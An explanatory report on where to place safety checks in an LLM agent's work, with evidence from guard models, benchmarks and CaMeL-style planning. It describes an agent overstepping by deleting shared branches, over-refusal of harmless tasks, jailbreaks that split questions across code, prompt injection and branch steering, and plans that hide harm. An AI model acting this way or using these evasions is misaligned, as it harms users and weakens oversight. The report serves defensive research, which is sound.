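# Where to Put Safety Review in an LLM Agent's Work: Task Intake, Plan or Each Action

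## How an LLM agent works and where its work can be checked

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. On its own, it can answer a question or draft a letter, but a person has to act on the result. An LLM agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools and reading the results in a loop. The tools are ordinary software that can, for example, search files, run commands or send emails. Companies now sell agents that write software, browse the web and operate a computer through its screen, and some work for hours with nobody watching.

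An agent that can delete files might delete the wrong one, so developers add safety checks. They disagree about where the checks belong. Developers can check the user's request, the agent's plan, each action just before it runs, or the finished work.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs. The software around the model combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, then sends the whole text to the model. The model outputs either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it outputs a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the result to the text and sends the longer text back to the model, which chooses its next step based on that result. The cycle ends when the model writes a message and makes no more tool calls.

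One request can set off hundreds of tool calls. Bolin also points out that a coding agent's main product is often the code it has changed on the user's machine. The closing message may be a single line saying the job is done.

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, gives a small example in its documentation. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in one file. The agent runs the tests, and three fail. It reads the file and its tests, edits the file, runs the tests again and reports that they all pass. The agent could not have specified the edit at the outset because it had not yet read the code.

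*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a survey of agent security by Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), separates a planner, which breaks the task into steps, from an actor, which carries out the steps by calling tools. In simple agents one model does both jobs. Codex gives its model a tool for writing down a plan and updating it along the way. Claude Code has a more formal "plan mode", described in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. In this mode the agent reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a plan, and the software normally blocks edits until the user approves the plan.

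*Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2025) defines a plan more strictly, as a complete sequence of tool calls, *T* = (*a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ), that the agent produces before it executes any of them. This is a strong assumption, because the agent with the failing tests had no such sequence, and the paper's own description of the loop has the agent return to planning whenever it has not yet reached the goal. The agent may therefore change a plan after a reviewer has approved it.

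### Four places for a check

The table lists the four checkpoints and the material available at each. A developer can give the checker only some of that material, and sometimes has good reason to.

| Check | When it runs | What the checker can read |
|---|---|---|
| Intake screening | Once per request, before the agent accepts the task | The request and any earlier conversation |
| Plan review | Once per plan, before any of its steps run | The request, the proposed steps, and whatever the agent found while exploring |
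| Action check | Before each tool call | The request, the earlier tool calls and their results, and the exact call that the agent now proposes |
| Finished-work review | After the agent stops | The request, every call and result, the changed files and the final message |

Commercial products divide the run in roughly this way. Anthropic lets users attach small programs called hooks to Claude Code. A hook can receive the user's prompt on submission, the text of a plan when the agent presents one, the tool's name and inputs before a call, and the tool's response afterwards. Microsoft also offers four points for checking agents, at user input, tool call, tool response and output, but none for the plan. A scan of tool responses covers what the agent reads rather than the actions it takes. A separate Microsoft specification lists eight points, the first before the agent begins running and the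 last at shutdown. Finer divisions are possible, but the four points in the table are enough to show the main dispute.

### A request to clean up old branches

Programmers commonly keep code in Git, which records successive versions of a project. A branch is a separate line of work within the project. Each programmer has local branches on their own machine, and the team shares remote branches on a server.

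Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes an example adapted from the company's log of internal incidents. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and may have meant only the local ones. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match some of them, and issued a command to delete the matches.

Anthropic uses the story to explain auto mode, its action check for Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several of the company's plans would start with that check switched on. But any of the four checks might have caught the deletion, and each would have examined different material.

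At intake, the checker has only the user's four-word request. The wording is harmless and common among programmers, and it doesn't mention the server or anyone else's work. An alert checker could ask whether the user means local or remote branches, but a checker that questioned every request this vague would soon annoy users.

Suppose the agent must write a plan first. The reviewer learns very little from "find branches with no recent activity and delete them", but nearly everything from "delete these fourteen branches from the shared server". How specific the plan is depends largely on how much the agent explored beforehand, because an agent that has already listed the branches can name them.

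The action check has the command itself, such as `git push origin --delete` followed by branch names. Since "origin" is the usual name for the shared server, the checker can tell that the deletion will affect more than the user's machine. It cannot tell from the command who created the branches or whether anyone still needs them. The agent may have looked that up, but Anthropic withholds tool results from its checking model so that hostile text in them cannot influence its decision. Anthropic says the check would block this command anyway, because the request was vague and the deletion was destructive and irreversible.

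A reviewer of the finished work can read the whole record, including the list of branches and the server's reply, but by then the branches are gone. The team can restore them if somebody still has a copy of the commits. Otherwise the work may be lost. Mistakes in ordinary file edits are easier to correct, because version control lets a programmer inspect the changes later. For this reason, Anthropic lets the agent edit most files inside the project without an action check.

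### Sources of danger

The same delete command could have several causes, and Anthropic lists four on the agent's side. An overeager agent understands the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorized to achieve it. For example, it might know that the branches are shared and delete them anyway to tidy the project. An agent can also make an honest mistake, such as taking a colleague's branch for its own. In a prompt injection, somebody plants instructions in a file, web page or tool result that redirect the agent from the user's task to the attacker's. A crude attempt would be a line in a project file instructing automated tools to remove every branch. Finally, a misaligned agent pursues aims of its own, and might delete a branch because the branch contains code for monitoring agents. When it published the list, Anthropic reported that it did not see this kind of misalignment in practice,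 though it tests each model for misalignment before release.

The list leaves out the user. Kim and colleagues classify attackers by their access to the agent, and one class covers people who can give it malicious input directly. A departing employee could ask for the deletion out of spite, and a perfectly obedient agent would carry it out. Kim and colleagues also consider attackers who have tampered with the model or its stored memory. An agent with a sabotaged model could behave much like an agent with its own aims, even though a person put those aims there.

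It can be hard to tell which of these dangers is present. Anthropic classes the branch deletion as overeager behavior but also says the agent misinterpreted an instruction, which sounds more like an honest mistake. The label may hardly matter for an action check, because the command does the same damage whatever prompted it, but it matters a good deal when choosing where to put the check. The spiteful employee is present at intake, while the planted instruction reaches the agent only when the agent opens the file, which may be long after a reviewer has approved the plan.

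### Blocking, reporting and the choice of reviewer

Some checks block the agent, while others only add a note. Microsoft calls these settings "annotate and block" and "annotate", and currently supports only "annotate and block" for agents. A block doesn't necessarily end the run. In Claude Code, the agent receives a rejection message in place of the tool's result, and it typically tries another approach or tells the user that it could not proceed. A review of finished work can also block later steps, such as releasing a report or merging new code into the main project, but it can't block a deletion that has already happened.

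Whether a check blocks the agent can depend on small engineering choices, such as when the check runs and what happens if it fails. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, developers can run an input check either before the agent starts or in parallel with it. Running it in parallel saves time, but the agent may already be working when the check finishes. If a Claude Code hook crashes or times out before a tool call, the default in most setups is to let the call continue through the normal permission process. Users who want a failed check to stop the agent generally have to configure it that way. OpenAI advises developers of cybersecurity agents to make failed checks stop the agent.

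The reviewer can be a fixed rule, a model or a person. A rule might refuse every command that contains `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything inside it. A guard model is a separate model that only judges requests, plans or actions. Unlike the rule, it can compare a command with what the user asked for. A person can ask a colleague whether she still needs her branch, but the agent has to wait. OpenAI's toolkit therefore has a separate mechanism for human approval, which pauses the run, saves its state, and resumes it once someone has approved or rejected the action.

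### Measuring a check's errors

Any of these reviewers will make mistakes in both directions. Imagine a check that judges 10,000 tool calls, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful calls | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless calls | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the check blocks or flags, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. The false negative rate is the share of harmful items that it lets through, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. Recall is one minus the false negative rate, here 80%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 80 out of 179, or about 45%. The base rate is the share of all checked items that are harmful, here 1%.

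Harmful calls are so rare in this example that more than half of the blocks are mistaken, even though the check blocks only one harmless call in a hundred. If only 10 of the 10,000 calls were harmful and both error rates stayed the same, the check would block 8 harmful calls and about 100 harmless ones, and precision would fall to roughly 7%.

A developer therefore cannot calculate precision, the share of alarms that are genuine, from the two error rates alone. For instance, Anthropic measured its action check's false positive rate on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' real work, and its false negative rate on a separate collection of 52 overeager actions. Precision also depends on how rare overeager actions are, which the separate collection doesn't show.

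When a single request leads to hundreds of actions, a false positive rate of 1% per action produces far more false alarms than a rate of 1% per request.

### The disagreement

An intake screen runs once per request and a plan review once per plan, so even a slow, careful check adds little time to a long run. But both checks have little information to work with. A reviewer can't tell from "clean up old branches" that the agent is about to delete a colleague's work, and the plan may be no more specific. An action check can examine the exact command, but it must run repeatedly, and each run adds some delay and another chance of a false alarm. A review of the finished work can draw on the fullest record, but it happens after any harm has been done.

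Researchers and vendors recommend different places for safety checks. Huang and colleagues favor checking the plan because it sets out the whole intended sequence before any of it runs. OpenAI tells developers who need checks around every tool call to put them next to the tool that causes the side effect. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), which presents a safety framework for agents, argues against checking every call, because the delays would add up, and places its guard just before the agent's final reply. This spares the user a good deal of waiting, but it would not have saved the branches, because the agent deletes them with a tool call, which runs before the final reply.

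## The case for screening the task at intake

An intake screen would have run before the agent listed any branches. The agent has changed nothing until it accepts a task, so a refusal at intake wastes a little of the user's time but loses no data. A refusal halfway through can be much worse, because it may leave a database half converted or an email sent to only three of ten customers.

Users also tend to state their purpose in the request. A request for an app that secretly copies a partner's messages, for example, is easy to judge. The individual steps are harder to judge, because creating files, asking the phone for permission to read notifications and opening a network connection are also part of building a legitimate messaging app. An action check that also reads the request can recognize the purpose of these steps, but it has to do so again at every step.

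Someone should also be responsible for deciding whether to do the work at all. An action check approves only individual steps, and even if every step is approved, the whole run may be one that nobody would have agreed to. At intake, a company can check the whole task against a written policy and record who accepted it. The screener can also ask questions before work begins. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns earlier than previous models, for instance by asking what a requested artifact is for before starting work on it.

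### Trained refusal and separate classifiers

The simplest option is to have the agent's own model screen requests, since this needs no extra software. Developers train the model on examples of requests it should decline, then use reinforcement learning to reward it for declining harmful requests and helping with harmless ones. But this leaves the whole decision to the model that an attacker is trying to manipulate, and a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards) can get it to accept a harmful request.

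The alternative is a guard model that reads the request and outputs a verdict. Developers can retrain it without changing the agent. In a well-documented example, Sharma, Tong and colleagues built classifiers at Anthropic to stop a chatbot from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025).

Sharma and colleagues start from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. In the chemical version, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and acquiring restricted chemicals is forbidden. They use a language model without safety training to generate requests and answers under each heading. They then translate and paraphrase these examples, wrap them in known jailbreaks, and use a model to generate further attacks. They train a language model on the labeled examples and a pool of ordinary harmless requests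 to predict whether a new request is harmful. When the policy changes, they can edit the list and generate new examples. A second classifier checks the chatbot's output as it appears and can cut it off.

With both classifiers, the system blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the chatbot alone. It refused about 19 more conversations (0.38%) in a sample of 5,000 from real traffic, and it cost 23.7% more to run. Nearly all of the added cost must have come from the input side, because the average input in the sample was about 19,300 tokens (word fragments) long and the average output about 600.

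The most useful figures for the intake argument come from a test on a sample of prompts from people paid to attack the system. With only the chatbot's own training as a defense, 14% of attacks succeeded. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%, so the input classifier accounted for most of the reduction. However, these figures come from an early prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, and a filter that blocks that much ought to catch most attacks. An improved pair of classifiers did better still on the same prompts while refusing about 1.7% of traffic, though nobody had designed those prompts to beat the improved pair.

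### What the 2026 successor changed

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two ways to get past the older design. An attacker could scatter a harmful question through the functions of a codebase and tell the model to reassemble it, so the input classifier received only harmless fragments. An attacker could also have the model answer in riddles or code words, which the output classifier could not interpret without the question.

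Cunningham and colleagues responded by replacing the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt and then the reply as it appears. In tests with human attackers, serious vulnerabilities fell from about 19 to about 9 per million attempts. The new classifier required 50% more computation, so they put a filter that needs little computation in front of it. This filter is a linear probe, a simple calculation on numbers the chatbot's model already produces internally. The probe checks all traffic and passes the suspicious part, about 5.5%, to a larger classifier.

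In a month-long trial on real traffic, the final system flagged 0.05% of queries. It used 3.5% as much computing as the older design, and attackers found one serious vulnerability in roughly 198,000 attempts. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, but their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The reduction in computing is therefore much more impressive than the drop in refusals.

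This is a mixed result for intake screening. Careful screening now takes very little compute, but the researchers who had one of the best input filters gave it up because a request read in isolation can hide too much. Their new system is, strictly speaking, an intake check that keeps running after intake. Both systems cover a narrow set of catastrophic topics, so neither would have flagged a request to clean up branches. Sharma and colleagues tested theirs on a chatbot, which leaves open how it would perform elsewhere.

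### How often agents refuse harmful tasks

*AgentHarm* (2024), a benchmark by Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, was an early attempt to measure refusal in agents rather than chatbots. It gives agents simulated tools and malicious multi-step tasks, along with harmless counterparts to those tasks. One judge model scores how much of the task the agent completed, from 0 to 1, and another checks for a refusal. The simulated user sends only an opening prompt. The benchmark tests only basic agent skills, so it does not measure what a very capable agent would do with a week and real network access.

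*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) ran the benchmark's 176 tasks on models released in 2025. The last column gives the refusal rate on the harmful tasks with a simple jailbreak added.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Harmful tasks refused, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94.3% | 27.8% | 91.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.6% | 19.3% | 94.9% |
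| GPT-5.2 | 48.9% | 11.4% | 56.8% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 47.7% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 44.3% | 11.4% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.2% | 0.0% | 26.7% |

A developer who relies on trained refusal gets a very different check depending on which model runs the agent. The two models that refused harmful tasks most often also refused harmless ones most often. With DeepSeek 3.2, a short piece of text removed the check altogether.

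A model that doesn't refuse a harmful task may still fail to complete it. GPT-5.2 refused only about half of the harmful tasks, but its average completion score on them was 10.1%, against 62.3% on the harmless versions. The benchmark also counts a refusal at any point in the run, including after several tool calls, so some of the refusals in the table happened after intake.

Trained refusal also depends on facts that should not matter. When Yildirim put a short biography of the user before the task, mentioning an office job and a liking for movies, Claude Opus 4.5's refusal rate on harmless tasks rose from 27.8% to 38.1%. It rose to 46.0% when the biography also mentioned a mental health condition. A written intake policy that treated people this way would be dropped after the first complaint.

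More recent Claude models seem to refuse fewer legitimate requests, though on a different test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports tests of the model as a coding agent without its extra production safeguards. Anthropic wrote 61 malicious requests, such as for malware or software to monitor someone without consent, and ran each ten times. The agent refused 90.3% of the time. It helped with 98.4% of a matching set of sensitive but permitted requests. On 112 harmful tasks that involved operating a computer, it refused 85.7%, while Claude Opus 5 refused 93.8%.

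Even when the request is plainly malicious, a current agent accepts it about one time in ten. The average doesn't show whether the same few requests got through every time or whether almost any request would get through if repeated enough times. The second would be worse, because a user who is refused can ask again.

### Harmful content inside a harmless request

A screen that looks for harmful tasks can miss harmful content in the material a user supplies. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) paired 1,357 harmful passages with nine ordinary tasks, such as translating, summarizing or polishing a text. GPT-5.2 produced a harmful response in 35.5% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 38.9%. Llama 3, an older and smaller model, did so in 4.3%. Translation led to harmful responses most often, in 51.2% of cases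 across the nine models tested.

The models could often recognize the problem when told to look for it. In a smaller test with hateful passages, GPT-3.5 Turbo translated every passage under normal instructions. When Chu and colleagues told the models to perform a safety check first, GPT-3.5 Turbo's translation rate fell to 27.7% and GPT-4 Turbo's fell below 5%. This is good evidence for screening tasks in a separate step at intake, rather than relying on the model to notice problems while it works.

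Chu and colleagues also placed existing guard models in front of the chatbots to screen the input. They tested 94 hateful passages, first alone and then each hidden among three harmless ones from news sites. In a third test, the guard read the mixed text in chunks of at most 300 words. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 still gave a harmful translation.

| Input safeguard | Passage alone | Hidden among harmless text | Hidden, but checked in chunks |
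|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 5.3% | 89.4% | 34.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.0% | 95.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.0% | 75.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.0% | 5.3% | 1.1% |

Adding a few news stories to the input made the three Meta guards tested nearly useless. Checking the input in chunks restored most of their performance, although each chunk adds another chance of a false alarm. The fourth guard, from OpenAI, did far better, but partly because Chu and colleagues had built their collection by keeping the passages it flagged.

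I would not read all of these responses as failures. -

A content moderator or the person who received a threat may need it translated to act on it. Chu and colleagues cite the code of ethics of one international translators' association, which requires members to refuse material that could harm the public interest, but a human translator can ask who wants the text and why.

The experiment also favored intake screening because the user pasted the harmful passage into the request. An agent's user can instead name a file, which the agent would open later, so the screen would have only the file name to check.

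### Requests with good and bad uses

An intake screen, however accurate, cannot detect some dangers, such as a prompt injection in a web page that the agent has not opened yet. A user can also divide a harmful aim among several requests that each look innocent, and a screen that reads one request at a time will struggle to detect this.

Even when the danger is present in the request, the wording may not show whether the user means harm. A security engineer and an attacker can both ask an agent to find weaknesses in a program. Anthropic's rule for Fable 5.1 permits the search in source code, the text that programmers write, and blocks it in compiled programs, the form that users receive, because defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. Anthropic accepts that the rule will block some innocent people.

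The user could explain the purpose but could also lie. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorization that it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5. This weakens the case for relying on stated purpose, which works best when users are honest about what they want. For some users, Anthropic therefore vets the person or organization instead of the request, and gives those it approves a version with looser restrictions.

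### Routing risky tasks instead of refusing them

When it is unclear at intake whether a task is safe, the screen can send it to a more restricted process instead of accepting or refusing it outright. There, a person must approve the plan or a stricter guard model checks each action. A false alarm then delays the task instead of blocking it, so the developer can use a more sensitive screen.

In the cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first stage can flag 5.5% of traffic because a flag leads only to closer review. The system as a whole blocks 0.05%.

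When Anthropic's classifiers flag a request to Fable 5.1, on most interfaces the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. The classifiers fired consistently across Anthropic's tests of offensive computer skills, and the company concludes that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 would.

Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions with the earlier Fable 5 did not involve this fallback. The burden falls very unevenly, however. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that one testing company, Artificial Analysis, recorded a fallback on roughly 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions, while another, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. A LessWrong commentary, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: The System Card*, defends the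 arrangement, arguing that the practical alternative is using the older model for everything, but urges Anthropic to reduce fallbacks to 1% and then 0.1%.

These examples show that routing can work at scale, but they don't closely match what an agent developer needs. Switching to a weaker model makes sense when the danger is expert knowledge, but a weaker model is no safer with a delete command and may be less safe. Neither of Anthropic's systems sends doubtful tasks to a person for plan approval or to a tighter sandbox, so their figures are little evidence of how well those options would work.

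A router also has to detect the risk, and nothing in the request "clean up old branches" indicates one. A developer could instead route tasks by what the agent can access rather than by what the user wrote. Any task with permission to delete from the shared server would then go to the stricter checks. That rule would have caught the branch cleanup, along with a great many tasks that didn't need them.

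## The case for reviewing the plan before anything runs

If the agent in the branch cleanup must first list the branches it plans to delete, a reviewer can object while they all still exist. Huang and colleagues argue for review at this point because the agent has set out its whole plan and carried out none of it. They add that most agents already have a planning stage, so a check there should suit many designs. Rejecting a bad plan, like refusing a task at intake, leaves nothing half done.

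### What a whole plan reveals

Some dangers come from a combination of steps. *PlanGuard* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that plans to turn on a burner and then put napkins beside the stove. Given the current state of the kitchen, either step is safe on its own, but together they may start a fire.

To test whether reading the whole plan helps, Chen and colleagues prepared a safe and an unsafe plan for each of 50 household tasks. They chose unsafe plans in which every step looks harmless by itself. Their guard model, PlanGuard-2B, judged the plans in two ways. The counts below follow from its published accuracy and F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

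| What the guard judged | Unsafe plans caught | Safe plans flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Each step separately | 30 of 50 | 24 of 50 |
| The whole plan at once | 44 of 50 | 27 of 50 |

Reading the whole plan caught 14 more unsafe plans but raised three more false alarms, and the guard still flagged more than half of the safe plans. The comparison also favors plan review, because the model had trained on whole plans and, in the step-by-step test, judged every step against a picture of the kitchen before the robot had done anything. An action check on a working robot would see that the burner was already lit when it judged the step with the napkins. The experiment therefore shows that a plan reviewer beats a weak baseline, a check with no memory of earlier steps.

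Missing steps make a better argument. An action check judges the calls that an agent proposes, and it can't easily object to a call that the agent never makes. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe an agent that helps a company's security team and must resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. A plan that opens a ticket and then forgets it breaks the rule, even if every call in the plan is acceptable. In their notation, the rule is:

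Always(open(ticket) ⇒ Eventually(closed(ticket)))

CaMeLoT checks such rules automatically. It converts a plan written as a short program into a finite-state machine, a map of the points the program can reach and the moves between them. Software called a model checker then searches every path through the map for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the planning model receives a description of that path and tries to repair the plan.

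Early checking can save money too. Suppose the agent needs approval before it disconnects a computer from the network, but its plan leaves out the approval. A check on each action would stop the agent only at the disconnection, perhaps after a long investigation. CaMeLoT would find the omission before the investigation began. However, it needs a plan with explicit steps and branches, and the way it simplifies loops can make it reject some safe plans.

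### Training a guard model on synthetic plans

Developers have few real examples of harmful plans for training a guard model, and companies seldom publish the ones they have. Huang and colleagues therefore built AuraGen, a program that generates harmful plans. A language model invents a user's request and a harmless plan for it. A model then adds one of eight kinds of risk to the plan, such as a privacy violation or a financial loss, in one of four ways.

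| Kind of injection | Change to the harmless plan |
|---|---|
| Single step | Replaces one action with a harmful one |
| Several steps | Replaces a run of consecutive actions with a coordinated harmful sequence |
| New branch | Cuts the plan off partway and gives it a different, harmful ending |
| Bridged branch | Inserts a harmful detour but keeps the original last action |

The bridged branch imitates an agent that hides its misbehavior by finishing the job as expected. Another model scores each altered plan on five criteria, including whether the steps after the change still make sense, and a filter discards poor examples. Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 plans for training. The median plan had nine actions, and the longest had about 48.

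Agents write their plans in many formats, so the next component is an adapter, a model that rewrites bulleted lists, XML, JSON and other layouts into a single form. The guard model, Safiron, reads the rewritten plan and outputs a verdict, a risk category and a short explanation. Huang and colleagues first trained a model with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, to imitate labeled examples. They then used reinforcement learning, which gave it a full point for approving a harmless plan or flagging a risky one with the right category, and half a point for flagging a risky one with the wrong category.

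The mix of training examples mattered more than their number. Changing the mix from three harmless plans per harmful one to four harmful plans per harmless one raised the detection rate for risky plans by 15 to 20 percentage points. Increasing the training set from 2,000 to 10,000 plans often added only two to five points. Huang and colleagues settled on the mostly harmful mix. Real agents presumably produce mostly harmless plans, so a guard trained this way could be too suspicious in use.

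### Results on Pre-Exec Bench

Huang and colleagues built Pre-Exec Bench to test guards on plans. It contains 1,001 harmless plans and 671 risky ones. Eight openly available models wrote the plans and injected the risks. Three human reviewers then assessed each pair of plans, and the researchers kept only the pairs that all three approved.

The published results include each model's accuracy over all plans and a figure labeled "harmful detection precision". By the paper's own definition, this second figure is recall, the share of risky plans that the model caught. Together the two give the false positive rate:

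- GPT-5 judged 42.5% of the 1,672 plans correctly, or about 711. It caught 99.0% of the 671 risky plans, or about 664. The difference, about 46, is the number of harmless plans it approved, so it flagged about 955 of the 1,001, or 95%.
- Safiron judged 94.9% of all plans correctly, or about 1,587, and caught 97.3% of the risky ones, or about 653. It therefore approved about 934 harmless plans and flagged about 67, or 7%.

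The same calculation for some of the other models gives the last column of this table.

| Model | Accuracy | Risky plans caught | Harmless plans flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.5% | 99.0% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.8% | 97.8% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 82.2% | 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% | 79.3% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65.2% | 60.2% | 31% |
| Safiron | 94.9% | 97.3% | 7% |

Approving every plan unread would be right 59.9% of the time, and rejecting every plan 40.1%. GPT-5 was barely more accurate than rejecting every plan. DeepSeek-V3, the most accurate general model, was about five points more accurate than approving every plan.

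Safiron looks far better, but it had a large advantage because it trained on plans with the same eight risk categories and four kinds of injection that Huang and colleagues used to build the benchmark. They also trained one of their filters for the training data on the reviewers' decisions about which benchmark plans to keep. Safiron's 7% false alarm rate is still high when risky plans are rare. If one plan in a hundred were risky, a guard with Safiron's error rates would raise about seven false alarms for every real one.

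A smaller test is somewhat reassuring. Two experts edited harmless plans into harmful ones for two multi-agent systems, giving 50 harmful and 50 harmless plans per system. With the adapter in place, accuracy stayed above 90%, a little below the benchmark result. The risks were still invented, although by people rather than models.

Newer results suggest that much of a high score on Pre-Exec Bench comes from learning how its plans are made. In *TRACE*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several small models on the benchmark. Qwen3-8B scored 60.5% without special training, about what approving every plan would score. Ordinary training on labeled examples raised its score to 90.5%. Their own method, which gives the model a compressed summary of the evidence alongside the full text, reached about 92%. But when a model trained the ordinary way on Pre-Exec Bench was tested on another agent-safety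 benchmark, it gave nearly the same answer every time. Their own method coped better with the change. They describe Pre-Exec Bench as more synthetic and more regular than the other benchmarks they used.

Hong and colleagues tested no frontier models, so the table's figures for general models are still for systems from 2024 and 2025. Chen and colleagues provide more recent figures, but for household robots. On one set of 250 safe and 250 unsafe plans, GPT-5.5's published scores imply that it caught about 70% of the unsafe plans and flagged 8% of the safe ones. Claude Opus 4.6 caught about 84% of the unsafe plans but flagged about a quarter of the safe ones. PlanGuard-2B, the trained guard, caught 88% and flagged about 9%.

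GPT-5's 95% therefore doesn't show how general models review plans today. The two tests use different plans, prompts and definitions of risk, and any of these could explain part of the gap. GPT-5.5 has almost the opposite fault from GPT-5, missing about three in ten unsafe plans. Before trusting either model as a reviewer, a developer would need to measure how often it misses unsafe plans and how often it flags safe ones, using the agent's own plans.

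### A plan guard inside a research agent

The tests so far examine plan review on its own. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety*, combine a plan guard with guards for the user's request, the sources and the final report. Their working system, DeepResearchGuard, protects agents that search the web and write long reports.

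The plan guard looks up similar past cases, then assigns the plan a category and a severity from 1 to 3. At severity 3, it stops the run or requests a new plan. At lower severities, it edits the plan and lets the agent continue. If the guard's confidence is low, it refers the decision to a person. Editing at this checkpoint is useful because the agent can follow the corrected plan from the first step.

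Across versions of the system built on five models, the plan guard missed between 10% and 15% of risky plans. Its false positive rate varied much more, from 16% with GPT-5 to 58% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The F1 scores barely reflect this difference, ranging only from 0.88 to 0.93. F1 does not count correctly approved safe plans, and the published rates imply that risky plans greatly outnumbered safe ones in the test.

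Huang, Zou and colleagues also switched the guards on one at a time in a version built on OpenAI's o4-mini. They measured how often the system defended against a harmful query and how often it refused a harmless one.

| Guards in use | Defense success | Harmless queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4% | 13.7% |
| Request | 45.1% | 6.4% |
| Request and plan | 48.4% | 6.5% |
| Request, plan and sources | 50.1% | 6.8% |
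| All four | 53.7% | 6.5% |

The request guard added 12.7 points and the plan guard 3.4. The plan guard ran second, so it could improve only on what the request guard had missed, and nobody measured it alone. The gap may therefore overstate the advantage of intake screening. The test queries also came largely from existing collections of harmful prompts, where the danger is already in the user's words and plan review adds little. A fair test of plan review would include more tasks like the branch cleanup, where an innocent-looking request leads to a plan that looks harmful. This test has few of them.

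### Fixing the plan before the agent reads untrusted data

Plan review is more powerful if the agent must keep to the plan. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, a 2025 design, enforces this to protect agents from prompt injection. Nikolaou and colleagues illustrate it with a simple task in which an agent must find Bob's email address in some messages and send him a note about a meeting.

One language model, the planner, reads only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the messages, extracts the address and sends the note. A second model reads the messages and returns the address, but it has no access to tools. Ordinary software runs the program and makes the tool calls. Suppose one of the messages contains an attacker's instruction to forward the user's files. The planner never reads it and the second model cannot act on it, so the instruction cannot add a step to the plan.

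An attacker can still corrupt a value, for instance by making the second model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it applies a rule to those records to decide whether to allow the call. Even this design, the strictest form of planning in advance, checks each action.

Simple rules about where values come from can block legitimate actions and allow harmful ones. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) discusses a CaMeL rule that allows a payment only if the user supplied the recipient. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the recipient's details may be in the invoice, and the rule blocks a legitimate payment. If the user asks the agent to repay Joe for some flowers, the agent may look up the price on a web page. An attacker who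 controls the page could inflate the amount, and the rule would allow the payment because the user supplied the recipient.

Fixed plans also make the agent less capable. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner has to write every step before it sees the screen, so it must allow for cookie notices, failed clicks and windows that may already be open. The average plan contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo, an earlier benchmark in which agents use tools such as email and calendars. Roughly half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that the run never used.

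On OSWorld, a benchmark of realistic computer tasks, frontier models using this design kept at most 57% of their usual performance, while some smaller open models improved by up to 19%. The frontier models' loss is a serious drawback for a company that wants the strongest available agent, but it may be acceptable where a successful injection would be disastrous.

The protection is also limited, because an attacker who can't add steps can still influence which of the planned branches the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one attack, they put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The approved plan told the agent to deal with any cookie notice, so it clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. A reviewer would have had no reason to reject that plan. Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's rules about values, because a click at given coordinates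 could log in, delete a file or open an advertisement, depending on what is there.

### When the run departs from the plan

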